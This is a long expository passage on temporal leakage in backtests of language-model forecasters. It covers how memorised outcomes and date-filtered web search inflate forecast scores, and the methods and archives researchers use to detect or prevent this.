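Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models, using questions from ForecastBench's archive, which stores a crowd forecast for each question. For each model, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so it should not have known the outcomes. This left between 332 and 767 questions per model. They split these at the median resolution date and compared the model's gain over the crowd in the two halves. Four of the five models had a larger gain in the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale, and none of the four gaps is likely to be due to chance. A tester relying on the check would have concluded that four models remembered events from after their training ended.

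The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff (January 2026), so its clean questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The original gaps therefore seem to depend on how much time the questions covered. Over a longer period, the later questions are further from the cutoff, so the model's background knowledge is more out of date.

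The shrinking gaps are weak evidence for the stated cutoffs, though Zhang and Stadie also take them as support. If GPT-5, whose stated cutoff is September 2024, had learned some outcomes from early 2025, that leakage would not show up in a window that opens in March 2026 either. Training data from after the stated cutoffs could explain part of the original gaps, though the cutoffs would have to be wrong for four models from three developers.

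### Why scores alone cannot measure leakage

A backtest score reflects skill, recency and leakage. Skill is the forecasting ability being tested. Recency is the advantage that legitimate information gives a model on events close to its training cutoff. For example, training data up to December 2025 covers the candidates in an election the following month but may contain nothing about those in an election a year later. Leakage is information from after the as-of date, such as the outcome. Recency and leakage both depend on how far a question is from the cutoff, so comparing scores before and after the cutoff measures their combined effect.

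Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate the two. Let *g* be the time from the cutoff to a question's resolution, so that *g* is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. Let *m*(*g*) be the model's average Brier score at that distance, which the tester can measure. Let *m*₀(*g*) be its honest score, the one it would have had with legitimate information only, and let *L*(*g*) be the amount by which leakage lowers the score. Then

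$$m(g) = m_0(g) - L(g)$$

The proof needs two premises:

- Before the cutoff, leakage does not make the average score worse, so *L*(*g*) ≥ 0.
- After the cutoff there is no leakage, so *L*(*g*) = 0.

Nobody knows in advance how recency affects a given model, so the honest score may vary with *g* in any way. The measured score equals the honest score after the cutoff, but before it the tester sees only the difference between two unknown numbers.

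Suppose a model's average score is 0.10 on questions from before the cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, where 1 is the worst possible score. Without leakage, it may have scored 0.20 on the older questions too, in which case leakage lowered its score by 0.10. It may also have scored 0.10 without leakage, because it knew more about those months. Both explanations predict the same forecasts and outcomes. Any score without leakage from 0.10 to 1 fits the data, so leakage may have lowered the score by anything from 0 to 0.90. Adding questions makes the 0.10 average more precise but does not narrow this range.

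Equal scores before and after a model's training cutoff don't rule out leakage. If the older questions are harder for the model, it may average 0.15 on both sets only because leakage improved its score on the older ones from 0.25.

Part of the range's width comes from implausible cases that the premises allow. Anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 0.5, so an honest score of 1 is not credible. Capping the honest score at 0.25 would cut the range in the first example to between 0 and 0.15. But the range would still include zero, and the cap is an assumption from outside the data. Testers need outside information of this kind, and the result depends on how well they can defend it.

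Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, prove a related result about single forecasts. If a tester tells a model to ignore an outcome it saw in training, any answer it gives is compatible with every possible honest forecast. A right answer may come from good reasoning or from memory, and a wrong one may be an honest mistake or an imitation of what forecasters believed at the time. The same holds for a model fine-tuned to forget, because a tester who sees only its answers cannot tell whether it has forgotten the outcome or is hiding it.

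In one study, GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, showed signs of recall. Researchers told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before the pretended cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it. Its accuracy was 40% after the real cutoff, though the data for that period cover only about five quarters. Monthly figures show a similar break. When researchers simply asked for the unemployment rate, GPT-4o's average error was 0.03 percentage points before the real cutoff and 0.26 after it.

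Lopez-Lira and colleagues also criticise the common compromise of reporting results from before the cutoff and adding a small clean sample to show that accuracy holds up. Suppose a model answers 70% of several thousand older questions correctly but would get only 60% of clean ones right. With 40 clean questions, a standard statistical test would detect that difference only about one time in four. They argue that a clean sample large enough to be informative should be the main result.

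They conclude that reliable tests need either events from after the cutoff or dated models. Zhang and Stadie are more optimistic about backtests because they try to estimate only the average effect of leakage over many questions, not what the forecast on any one question would have been without leakage. Their estimate depends on an extra assumption.

### What partial recall is worth

A model does not need to remember an outcome fully to gain from it. Suppose its honest forecast would be *h*, and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from *h* to the outcome *y*:

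$$p = (1-w)\,h + w\,y$$

With *w* = 0 nothing has leaked, and with *w* = 1 the model reports the outcome. Subtracting *y* from both sides gives *p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*), so the error shrinks by the factor 1 − *w*. The Brier score squares the error. If the honest Brier score is *b*₀ = (*h* − *y*)², the score with leakage is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the saving is

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2\,b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w)$$

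Take an honest forecast of 0.30 for an event that happened, which scores 0.49.

| Fraction recalled, *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Squared error penalises large errors most, so leakage that moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome removes three-quarters of the penalty. A model that only vaguely remembers how something turned out can therefore look much better at forecasting than it is.

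The reduction in the score also depends on *b*₀. If the honest forecast had been 0.90, its score would have been 0.01, so even perfect recall could lower it by only 0.01. Leakage matters most on questions where the honest forecast would have given the actual outcome a low probability. It can therefore inflate scores by very different amounts in two backtests, even if the model recalls the same share of outcomes in both.

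The law assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth and never past it. This can fail, for example when a model has read about polls from after the as-of date that favoured the eventual loser. For a single question, any forecast between *h* and *y* fits the law for some value of *w*, so the law can be tested only if *w* is similar across questions. The law applies only to squared errors. For a coding test scored by the share of problems solved, Zhang and Stadie derive a gain of *w*(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the honest success rate, so half the recall brings half the gain.

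### Two ways to estimate the inflation

The regression discontinuity method uses a model's training cutoff to separate leakage from forecasting skill. It assumes that performance without leakage changes gradually over time, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A model's general knowledge should be about as useful for a question that resolves a week before the cutoff as for one that resolves a week after. If the model's average Brier score is 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.20 just after, the method estimates that leakage lowered the score before the cutoff by 0.05.

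Real cutoffs are less sharp than this. Training text thins out before the cutoff, so the model may not have learned the newest outcomes. Some outcomes just after the cutoff may already be obvious from earlier text, as in an election with one-sided polls. Both problems make the jump smaller. If the stated cutoff is too early, some leaked questions are counted as clean. A sudden change in the kind of question asked can produce a jump without any leakage.

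The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. To estimate leakage for questions from a year before the cutoff, a tester has to assume how the score would have changed over that year without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for GPT-4o on coding problems, the estimated correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used.

The other method, difference in differences, gives the same questions to a control model that cannot have learned any of the outcomes, then compares how much each model's score changes. Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control scores 0.18 and 0.23. The tested model got worse by 0.08 and the control by 0.05. If recency and question difficulty account for the control's change and affect the tested model equally, the remaining 0.03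 is due to leakage. The control can be a worse forecaster overall, because the method uses only the changes.

The tester can then report a leakage-adjusted score by adding the estimated inflation to the measured Brier score. Here the adjusted score for the older questions is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, which needs an error range because the 0.03 is an estimate. A jump at the cutoff may not represent the older questions, so adding it in the same way would be a mistake. Even a sound adjustment corrects only the average and does not identify which forecasts to distrust.

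A suitable control is hard to find. It must have stopped training before any of the questions resolved, so it is usually an older model. But its performance without leakage must also change over time in the same way as the newer model's. A weak model may use recent knowledge so little that its scores barely change, and the calculation then counts the tested model's legitimate benefit from recent knowledge as leakage. For the model Qwen3.5, Zhang and Stadie estimated an inflation of 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although both uncertainty ranges include zero. A control that depends more on recent knowledge than the tested model does would hide real leakage.

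Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. In a test on coding problems, the method estimated GPT-5's score inflation at −0.119, which would mean that seeing the solutions had made it worse. The control models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so the assumption that they would change equally was false.

Zhang and Stadie also tried to detect partial recall without a reference date or a control. They asked each question in several wordings, averaged the forecasts and looked for excessive caution. If partial recall moves a model's forecasts only part of the way towards the outcomes, events it rates at 65% will happen much more than 65% of the time. Language models tend to be overconfident, which masks this effect unless the tester corrects for it first. On real questions, the result depended on which of two standard corrections they used. The method also misses complete recall, because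 a model that reports the outcome shows no excess caution.

### Leakage planted on purpose

To check their estimators against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens of filler text with short news-style documents mixed in. The documents covered forecasting questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff of April 2026. For one copy, the informed twin, the documents stated the outcomes. The other copy, the clean twin, was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed.

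The experiment used 988 questions on which the original model was not already confidently right. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its documents. With no copies, the twins' Brier scores were nearly the same, differing by −0.003. One copy improved the informed twin's score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063.

These twins learned the outcomes in a short round of extra training, whereas commercial models are trained on most of their text during pretraining. Zhang and Stadie therefore reanalysed published results from Hubble, a set of models that another team had trained from scratch on data containing known numbers of copies of test questions and answers. There too, inflation grew with the number of copies, from about 21 percentage points of accuracy at 16 copies to about 40 at 256. Hubble tested general knowledge and reasoning,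 so these results support the link between exposure and inflation but are weak evidence of its size in forecasting.

The researchers also used the twins to test the *w*(2 − *w*) law. They ranked the questions by the clean twin's error and divided them into fifths, estimated a single *w* from how far the informed twin's probabilities had moved, and used it to predict the inflation in each fifth. Since the Brier score follows arithmetically from the probabilities, this comparison mainly tests whether one *w* suits every question. With 64 copies, inflation was 0.010 on the fifth with the smallest errors and 0.128 on the fifth with the largest. The law predicted too much inflation on the hardest questions, where the observed inflation implied a *w* of about 0.16, compared with about 0.5 on the easiest three-fifths.

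Sorting by the clean twin's errors also exaggerates the contrast, because it picks out questions on which that twin happened to do badly. Zhang and Stadie repeated the analysis with the questions sorted by the crowd's uncertainty, which requires no knowledge of the outcome. Inflation with 64 copies was 0.068 in each of the two more certain thirds and 0.053 in the most uncertain third. Leakage inflated scores most on questions with surprising outcomes, but a tester could not have identified those questions in advance from the crowd's uncertainty.

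The final analysis estimated leakage in the twins without using any knowledge of what had been planted. The informed twin's score jumped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, and the clean twin's by only 0.012. At a date 120 days earlier, where there should be no jump, the estimate for the informed twin was −0.014. The method detected the leakage at the right date but overstated the score inflation, which averaged only 0.024 across the 988 questions.

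Part of the excess was an unintended effect of the planted cases. The answer was no in 83% of them, and the informed twin became more likely to answer no to any question. This did little harm on the older questions, where no was usually right, but made its forecasts worse on the newer ones, 35.5% of which resolved yes. A jump can therefore reflect both better scores before the cutoff and worse scores after it. Zhang and Stadie suspect that the harm is smaller in ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of text.

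### Leakage in deployed models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps at the cutoffs of four commercial or open models already in use. They used MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. Both have cutoffs in January 2026, so their training data may include many of the outcomes, but it should not change abruptly at the other models' cutoffs. The last column gives the smallest jump that the test would have detected four times out of five.

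| Model | Stated cutoff | Estimated jump | 95% interval | Smallest reliably detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |

All four intervals include zero, so the tests found no significant leakage. They could easily have missed some, because none of them could reliably detect a jump of 0.052, the size of the informed twin's jump.

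Comparisons with GPT-5 as the clean control gave similar results for Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3. All five had done better on the older questions, but none had a significantly positive gap after the adjustment. The smallest reliably detectable effects ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. The Qwen3.5 result is also harder to interpret because its developer gives only a year, 2026, as the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared questions from before and after July 2025, so the model may have seen outcomes from both periods. Leakage that raised both scores equally would not change the gap between them.

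A second test of GPT-5.5 did find a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's new forecasts on old questions with live forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. The live forecasts came from ForecastBench's archive and cannot contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over the earlier models was 0.078 larger before its December 2025 cutoff than after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

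The archived forecasts are a cleaner reference than the January 2026 models, which may have learned the same outcomes as GPT-5.5 and so cancelled part of its jump. That could explain why the first test found only 0.034. But the new estimate depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The researchers also found statistically significant jumps at dates with no cutoff, including one of 0.030 for GPT-5.5 on 1 April 2026, which suggests that their error ranges are too narrow. None of these false jumps was larger than 0.048. The evidence for leakage in GPT-5.5 is fairly good, but 0.078 is not a reliable estimate of how much its backtest scores are inflated, especially since the jump in the twin experiment was about twice the true average.

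The same approach found clear leakage on programming problems from dated online contests, where other researchers had already documented contamination. Relative to the controls, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 percentage points higher just before its cutoff than just after, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher. Neither model showed a significant jump at any of the other dates tested. The method can therefore detect leakage of this size.

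### The earlier evidence, read again

The recency problem may explain some of the gap that Li and colleagues found between older and newer questions when they told nine models to ignore everything after 1 January 2023. Their comparison with human forecasters suggests that the newer questions were not much harder. But it doesn't rule out recency, because the humans were following the news when they answered, while the models' knowledge of the newer questions was out of date.

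The older questions also resolved sooner after the pretended date of January 2023. They resolved before April 2024, at most 15 months after that date, while the newer ones resolved more than two years after it. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would have had to forecast further ahead on the newer questions and would probably have done worse on them, so the overall gap between the groups is weak evidence about how much leaked.

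The comparison of two models on the same late-2024 questions is more convincing because it is a small difference-in-differences test. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have learned the outcomes of these questions, and its Brier score was 0.094 worse on questions from after both models' cutoffs. GPT-5.1 should not have learned the outcomes, and its score was only 0.006 worse on the later questions. The gap between these two changes is 0.088, though the extra months of ordinary news in DeepSeek's training data could account for some of it. The figure is better evidence that leakage occurred than of its size, because it comes from only one pair of models and has no error range.

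Li and colleagues also found that each model's average score worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. A general change in question difficulty would have affected both models at the same time, so the different dates count against that explanation. However, these are quarterly averages, in which a steep but gradual decline as a model's knowledge becomes less recent can look like a jump. The jumps are also much larger than the effects Zhang and Stadie found. Their interval for the closely related DeepSeek-V3.1 ends at 0.055, so a jump of 0.17 should have been easy to detect. The two teams used different questions and prompts, and only Zhang and Stadie subtracted the crowd's error, so the quarterly jumps may include changes in difficulty unrelated to leakage.

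Models' written reasoning provides evidence of leakage that does not depend on their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used their claim-by-claim audit to compare three models, running without search, on 1,942 questions from before the models' cutoffs and 827 from after them. The leaked share of the reasoning on the older questions was 5.2% for Qwen3.5, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2% on the newer ones. The researchers attribute the leakage measured on the newer questions to invented facts that happened to have late dates. Better background knowledge from before the as-of date cannot explain why a model cites facts from after it. But these percentages cover only what the models wrote, and nobody can convert them into Brier points.

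### A test for stock forecasts

A tester can also look for leakage without comparing dates, by checking whether a model forecasts best on the cases it remembers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, do this with Llama 3.3, an open model with a December 2023 cutoff. They first give it only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and they measure recall by adding the probabilities of "up" and "down". Since the prompt contains no news, a confident answer has to come from training.

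Kodak is an extreme case. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999 when given only the name, ticker and date. If a backtest showed the model the loan headline and asked whether the news was good for the share price, a correct answer would be weak evidence of good judgement.

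Gao and colleagues collected 91,357 company headlines from 2012 to 2023 and had the model rate each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then related the next day's return *r* to the rating and to recall:

$$r = a \times \text{rating} + b \times \text{recall} + c \times (\text{rating} \times \text{recall}) + \text{other terms}$$

The coefficient *c* shows whether the ratings predict returns better when recall is high. If the model rates headlines without using its memory of the outcome, *c* should be zero. The estimate was 0.162, more than three times its standard error. A one-step improvement in the rating went with an extra return of 0.141 percentage points when the model recalled nothing and 0.303 points when recall was complete. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between rating and return by 32% of the link's average strength.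 In a second test, which used company earnings calls to predict investment spending, the corresponding increase was 12% and only just statistically significant.

They assume that the average squared error is proportional to (1 − *γL*)², where *L* is the strength of the memory and *γ* is how much the model uses it. This has the same form as the partial-recall law, with *γL* corresponding to *w*. The test can show that *γ* is above zero but does not estimate it, so it cannot produce a leakage-adjusted score.

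Recency is less of a problem here because the test compares companies on the same dates, but memorable cases may differ in other ways. The model is more likely to have memorized days with large price movements, and on those days even a rating that did not draw on memory would be associated with larger returns. That could make *c* positive without any leakage.

Gao and colleagues repeated the test on headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, and *c* was no longer significant. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because recall never exceeded 0.0001 in 7,806 queries, which left hardly any variation from which to estimate *c*. The near-disappearance of recall is more convincing, since the model had assigned a probability of at least 95% to knowing the direction in about 23% of cases before the cutoff.

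The 2024 headlines also show that the usual check can miss leakage. In 2024, a one-step improvement in the rating went with an extra return of 0.436 percentage points, about twice the 0.21 points for 2012–2023. A tester who compared only these two figures would have seen no sign of leakage in the earlier period.

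## Search results that reveal what happened later

Most forecasting systems can search the web, because a model without recent news forecasts poorly. In a backtest, the search tool should return only what was on the web at the as-of date. The easiest way to attempt this is to use a search engine's date filter. Adding "before:2021-11-11" to a Google query, for example, limits the results to pages that Google dates before 11 November 2021. Most backtests rely on such a filter or on the publication dates that pages report, according to *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

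A search with a date filter can still return information from after the cutoff. The search engine estimates a single date for each web address, from clues such as when it first indexed the page and the dates in the text. The filter checks that date, but the link leads to the current version of the page. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's table of past Apple share prices. The address is old enough to pass the filter, but the table gains a row every trading day.

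The short extracts under search results are current too. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) found this when it gave a simulated forecaster access to the Brave search engine. On a simulated date of 30 January 2026, the forecaster searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics and limited the results to January. Brave returned a fan-written encyclopedia page dated 9 January. The extract named all three medallists from the race, which was held in February, so the forecaster could see the result without opening the page.

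### An audit of two search engines

El Lahib and colleagues measured how common such leaks are. They took 393 Metaculus tournament questions that resolved from 2021 to 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries. The researchers ran these through Google with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question, or 38,879 in total. They repeated the searches on DuckDuckGo and collected 34,454 pages, with usable results for 389 of the questions.

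An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, then graded every page on how much its later information revealed about the answer. The model received the page, the question and the true answer. A grade of 0 meant the page had nothing relevant from after the date, 1 meant it had later information on the topic that did not help, 2 meant it had a weak hint, 3 a major hint, and 4 the answer itself. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at each grade or higher.

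| Worst leak among the question's pages | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, or worse | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Weak hint, or worse | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major hint, or worse | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of the pages on each engine contained information from after the date. On Google, the share was 46% for questions that opened in 2021 and 27% for those that opened in 2025, presumably because the older pages had more time to change.

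The rates in the table are high partly because so many pages were graded per question. A forecaster that opens ten pages per question will encounter a leak on fewer questions than one that opens a hundred. Grading errors also add up. If the grading model wrongly flagged a major hint in 1% of clean pages, 63% of questions with 100 clean pages would have at least one flagged page (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Two people checked the grading on 134 pages. The model's grades matched theirs exactly on 76%, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. That sample is too small to rule out a 1% error rate, so the 71% figure may be too high.

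The researchers then tested whether the leaks improve forecasts. They used 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. All the questions opened in 2025, after the training cutoff of gpt-oss-120b. That model forecast each question several times, each time with a different selection of the pages.

| Pages given to the model | Average number | Brier score |
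|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Clean pages only (grade 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Weak hints or worse | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Major hints or worse | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| The answer itself | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model was about as accurate with clean pages as someone who always answers 0.5, and its error was less than half as large with strongly leaking pages. It did slightly worse when it had only the pages with the answer. El Lahib and colleagues think the extra hints helped it interpret the answer and kept it from relying on a single misleading passage.

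The difference between 0.242 and 0.108 probably overstates the effect. El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge that the same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page in the same way both times. The grader also had the answer, so it could have mistaken a page with no later information for a leak because the page happened to suggest the correct answer. A forecaster given only pages that suggest the correct answer will do well even if none of them is a leak.

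The test also differs from an ordinary backtest, where a system retrieves both clean and leaking pages and the questions aren't chosen for having leaks. It shows that a model will use leaked answers when it finds them, but not how much leaks raise scores in a typical date-filtered backtest.

### How later information gets into old pages

The audit found four mechanisms, the simplest of which is an update to the page itself. One question, which opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The date-filtered search returned a missile-test database that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023.

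Later information can also appear beside an unchanged article. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 news article whose text contained nothing new, but the list of related articles next to it included a headline about a missile launch in December 2023.

Dates on pages can be wrong as well. For a question from November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland had joined in 2023. Checking a search engine's results against the dates printed on the pages does not catch this kind of error.

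The last way a page can reveal an answer is by omitting an event. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. One search result was a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, which listed no war. A forecaster can infer the answer from that omission, even though the page never states it. The grading rules capped the score of such pages at 3, so they do not count toward the 41% of questions whose answer appeared outright.

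### Old pages in a new order

Even if every page were unchanged since the as-of date, the choice and order of search results could leak information. A search engine ranks old pages with today's software, which reflects what has become important since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. The top result was misdated and contained later information. The second was an article on the Electoral College, which formally elects the US president. They argue that this article matches the query only because of 6 January 2021, when a crowd stormed the Capitol during the count of the electoral votes. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic.

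The wrongly dated page is a proven leak. For the other results, Paleka and colleagues can show what a search engine returns today, but they can only infer that later events caused the ranking, because nobody has the list that the same query would have produced in 2018. The article on the Electoral College could also appear without any leakage, since Congress already counted electoral votes on 6 January before 2021. Paleka and colleagues therefore present ranking leakage as a strong hypothesis.

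The size of the leak from search ranking is unknown. El Lahib and colleagues graded only the text of pages, so an old page that ranked highly because of later events would have counted as clean. Their forecasting test gives a rough indication. The clean pages, which had come through Google's current ranking, improved the Brier score by only 0.002. They should have helped more if the choice of pages had revealed much about the outcomes. But the model received about 73 clean pages per question, so their order hardly mattered. A forecaster that reads only the top few results could be more exposed.

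Filters cannot remove this kind of leakage, because there is no later text for them to find. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts, which involve no knowledge of the world, or with an embedding model trained before the as-of date. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A model trained before the as-of date cannot have learned which topics later became important. Both options may make the search results much worse.

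### Pages saved in advance

A frozen archive solves the problem of changing pages, because an unaltered copy saved before the as-of date cannot contain anything written later. Archive designs differ mainly in what they save, how they date it and how they rank it.

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) saves a separate set of web pages for each question. The company FutureSearch runs the test, which has hundreds of questions with tens of thousands of pages each. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, BTF-2, which has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. A third edition has 2,386 questions with as-of dates in late April and May 2026.

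The forecaster reaches these pages through RetroSearch, a tool FutureSearch built to imitate Google. RetroSearch sends the query to Google's live search, looks up each result in the archive, and drops any result without an archived copy. A simple language model then writes new extracts from the stored text. The forecaster never sees Google's current extracts or the current version of a page, but Google's current results still determine which stored pages it finds and in what order. Wang and colleagues add that the same query can return different results on different days because the live search keeps changing.

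FutureSearch crawls the pages for each question before the question resolves, so nobody can use this method to build a new set for a past date unless the pages were saved at the time. The pages also have to be captured before the as-of date, not just before the question resolves. A page saved between the two dates cannot report the outcome, but it can contain news that a forecaster on the as-of date would not have had.

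Ye and colleagues avoid crawling for each question by using an existing Reddit archive. Their system, Hindcast, holds about 221,000 posts and 18.1 million comments from 20 communities between January 2024 and January 2026. Every search and lookup compares the exact creation time of each post or comment with the as-of date, so a model cannot reach a later comment by following the thread under an earlier post.

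Later events can still affect which posts appear when Hindcast filters by creation time, because it also excludes anything with a voting score below 5, posts with fewer than three comments, and deleted posts. Votes and comments accumulate after a post appears. Hindcast sets its as-of date one day before each prediction market closes, so a post from the few days before that date may have passed the filter because readers voted or commented on it after learning that it was right. Users may also have deleted predictions that failed. Ye and colleagues do not measure either effect, and both should be small for older posts.

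The more obvious drawback is limited coverage. Giving models the Reddit archive lowered the Brier score of eight of the nine models tested, from 0.234 to 0.179 in the best case (Qwen3-32B). The gains came mostly on events that Reddit had discussed in substance beforehand, and searching made forecasts worse where Reddit held only speculation. These figures also depend on the choice of markets, since the researchers kept only those for which Reddit already supported the eventual outcome.

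### One news archive, different dates

Three other systems draw on CC-News, a collection of news pages that Common Crawl has been saving continuously since 2016. The collection records when the crawler captured each page, but the systems do not all use that date in the same way, which affects what can leak.

In FABench, Wang and colleagues include only pages captured before their as-of date of 1 July 2026. Their archive has 20.1 million captures from the preceding ten months and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in the last version saved before that date. They rank documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how often it contains the words in the query and gives rare words more weight. They calculate how rare a word is from the archive alone, so nothing from after 1 July affects the ranking. The capture cutoff also excludes some legitimate evidence, such as an article published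 on 28 June if the crawler first reached it on 3 July.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system from another team, has 18.8 million articles from the same collection. It dates each article by the publication or last-change date given on the page, and uses the capture date only if that information is missing. This recovers the article of 28 June. But if the newspaper updated the article on 2 July and left the original date in place, the archive would hold the 2 July text under 28 June, which is the same problem as the NATO page in the audit. The team also checks for text that gives away the outcomes of its questions, which should catch the worst cases but would not necessarily find ordinary news that is dated too early.

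Search results also depend on whether filtering happens before or after ranking. Forecast-Dojo removes later articles before it ranks the rest, so a later article cannot displace an earlier one in the results. RetroSearch ranks the whole present-day web and then drops the pages it cannot serve.

Goel and colleagues built FutureSim, which replays the news day by day. It starts on 24 December 2025 with 7.12 million articles and adds 244,000 more by late March. The forecasters can run commands on a computer, so a date limit in the search tool would not be enough. Goel and colleagues also cut off the forecasters' web access and let them read only the folders for days that have already passed in the simulation. They rank articles by combining word matching with an embedding model that finished training in mid-2025, months before the events in their questions. To the extent that FutureSim releases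 articles by publication date, it has the same weakness with updated articles as Forecast-Dojo.

In FABench, searching the live web helped more than searching the news archive on questions about technology, health and culture. These questions are often about whether an announced event will happen on schedule, and the best evidence is on the websites of companies and regulators, which a news crawler does not collect.

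### Screening the live web

Chai and colleagues let the forecaster search the live web but filter the results. In their system, Agentic Time Machine, a language model inspects everything the search tool returns before the forecaster sees it. The filtering model receives the question, the as-of date and the true answer, and removes any item that states or strongly implies the answer or carries a date later than the as-of date.

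Five models answered 61 past questions from FutureX and were scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better forecasts. They scored between 48 and 69 with unrestricted search and between 23 and 35 with filtered search, with individual models dropping by 25 to 37 points. For one question, GPT-5.4 had to forecast the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. It gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs with unrestricted search, but answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40 with filtered search.

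The drop shows that unrestricted search badly distorts a backtest, but it does not show that the filtered results match what a search would have returned at the time. A filter that deleted everything would also lower the scores. Without any search, the same models scored between 10 and 15, so the filtered results still helped them considerably. That help could come from legitimate evidence or from leaks the filter missed.

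Chai and colleagues checked 300 of the filter's decisions by hand, without looking at what the filter had decided. Among 150 search calls, it missed 2 of 26 leaks and blocked 4 of 124 clean results. Among 150 full pages, it caught all 41 leaks but blocked 14 of the 109 clean pages. With only 41 leaks in the sample, the true miss rate on full pages could still be as high as about 7%.

One leak it missed concerned the top film at the US box office on 19 March 2026. Google returned a page supposedly from April 2019, but the extract was about the weekend of 13 to 15 March 2026 and named *Hoppers*, the correct answer. An undated LinkedIn post caused a different error. It gave the closing value of Japan's Nikkei share index on another day, and a model forecasting the index adopted that number as its forecast.

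Even if only a small share of search results leak later information, many questions can be affected. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system with four layers of protection against leaks, but about 1.5% of the search results that remained after filtering still leaked. If these leaks were spread at random, a system that read 50 results per question would see at least one leak on 53% of questions. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make that share lower.

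Wang and colleagues use the live web as well as their archive, but filter the web results differently. Their tool searches Google for pages dated before 1 July, fetches each one and passes it to a language model for review. The model receives the page and the as-of date, but not the question or the answer. It removes advertisements and lists of related articles, then judges whether the rest could have been public before 1 July. If the rest contains later information or its timing is unclear, the tool withholds the whole page. The tool also blocks prediction markets so the forecaster cannot copy their prices.

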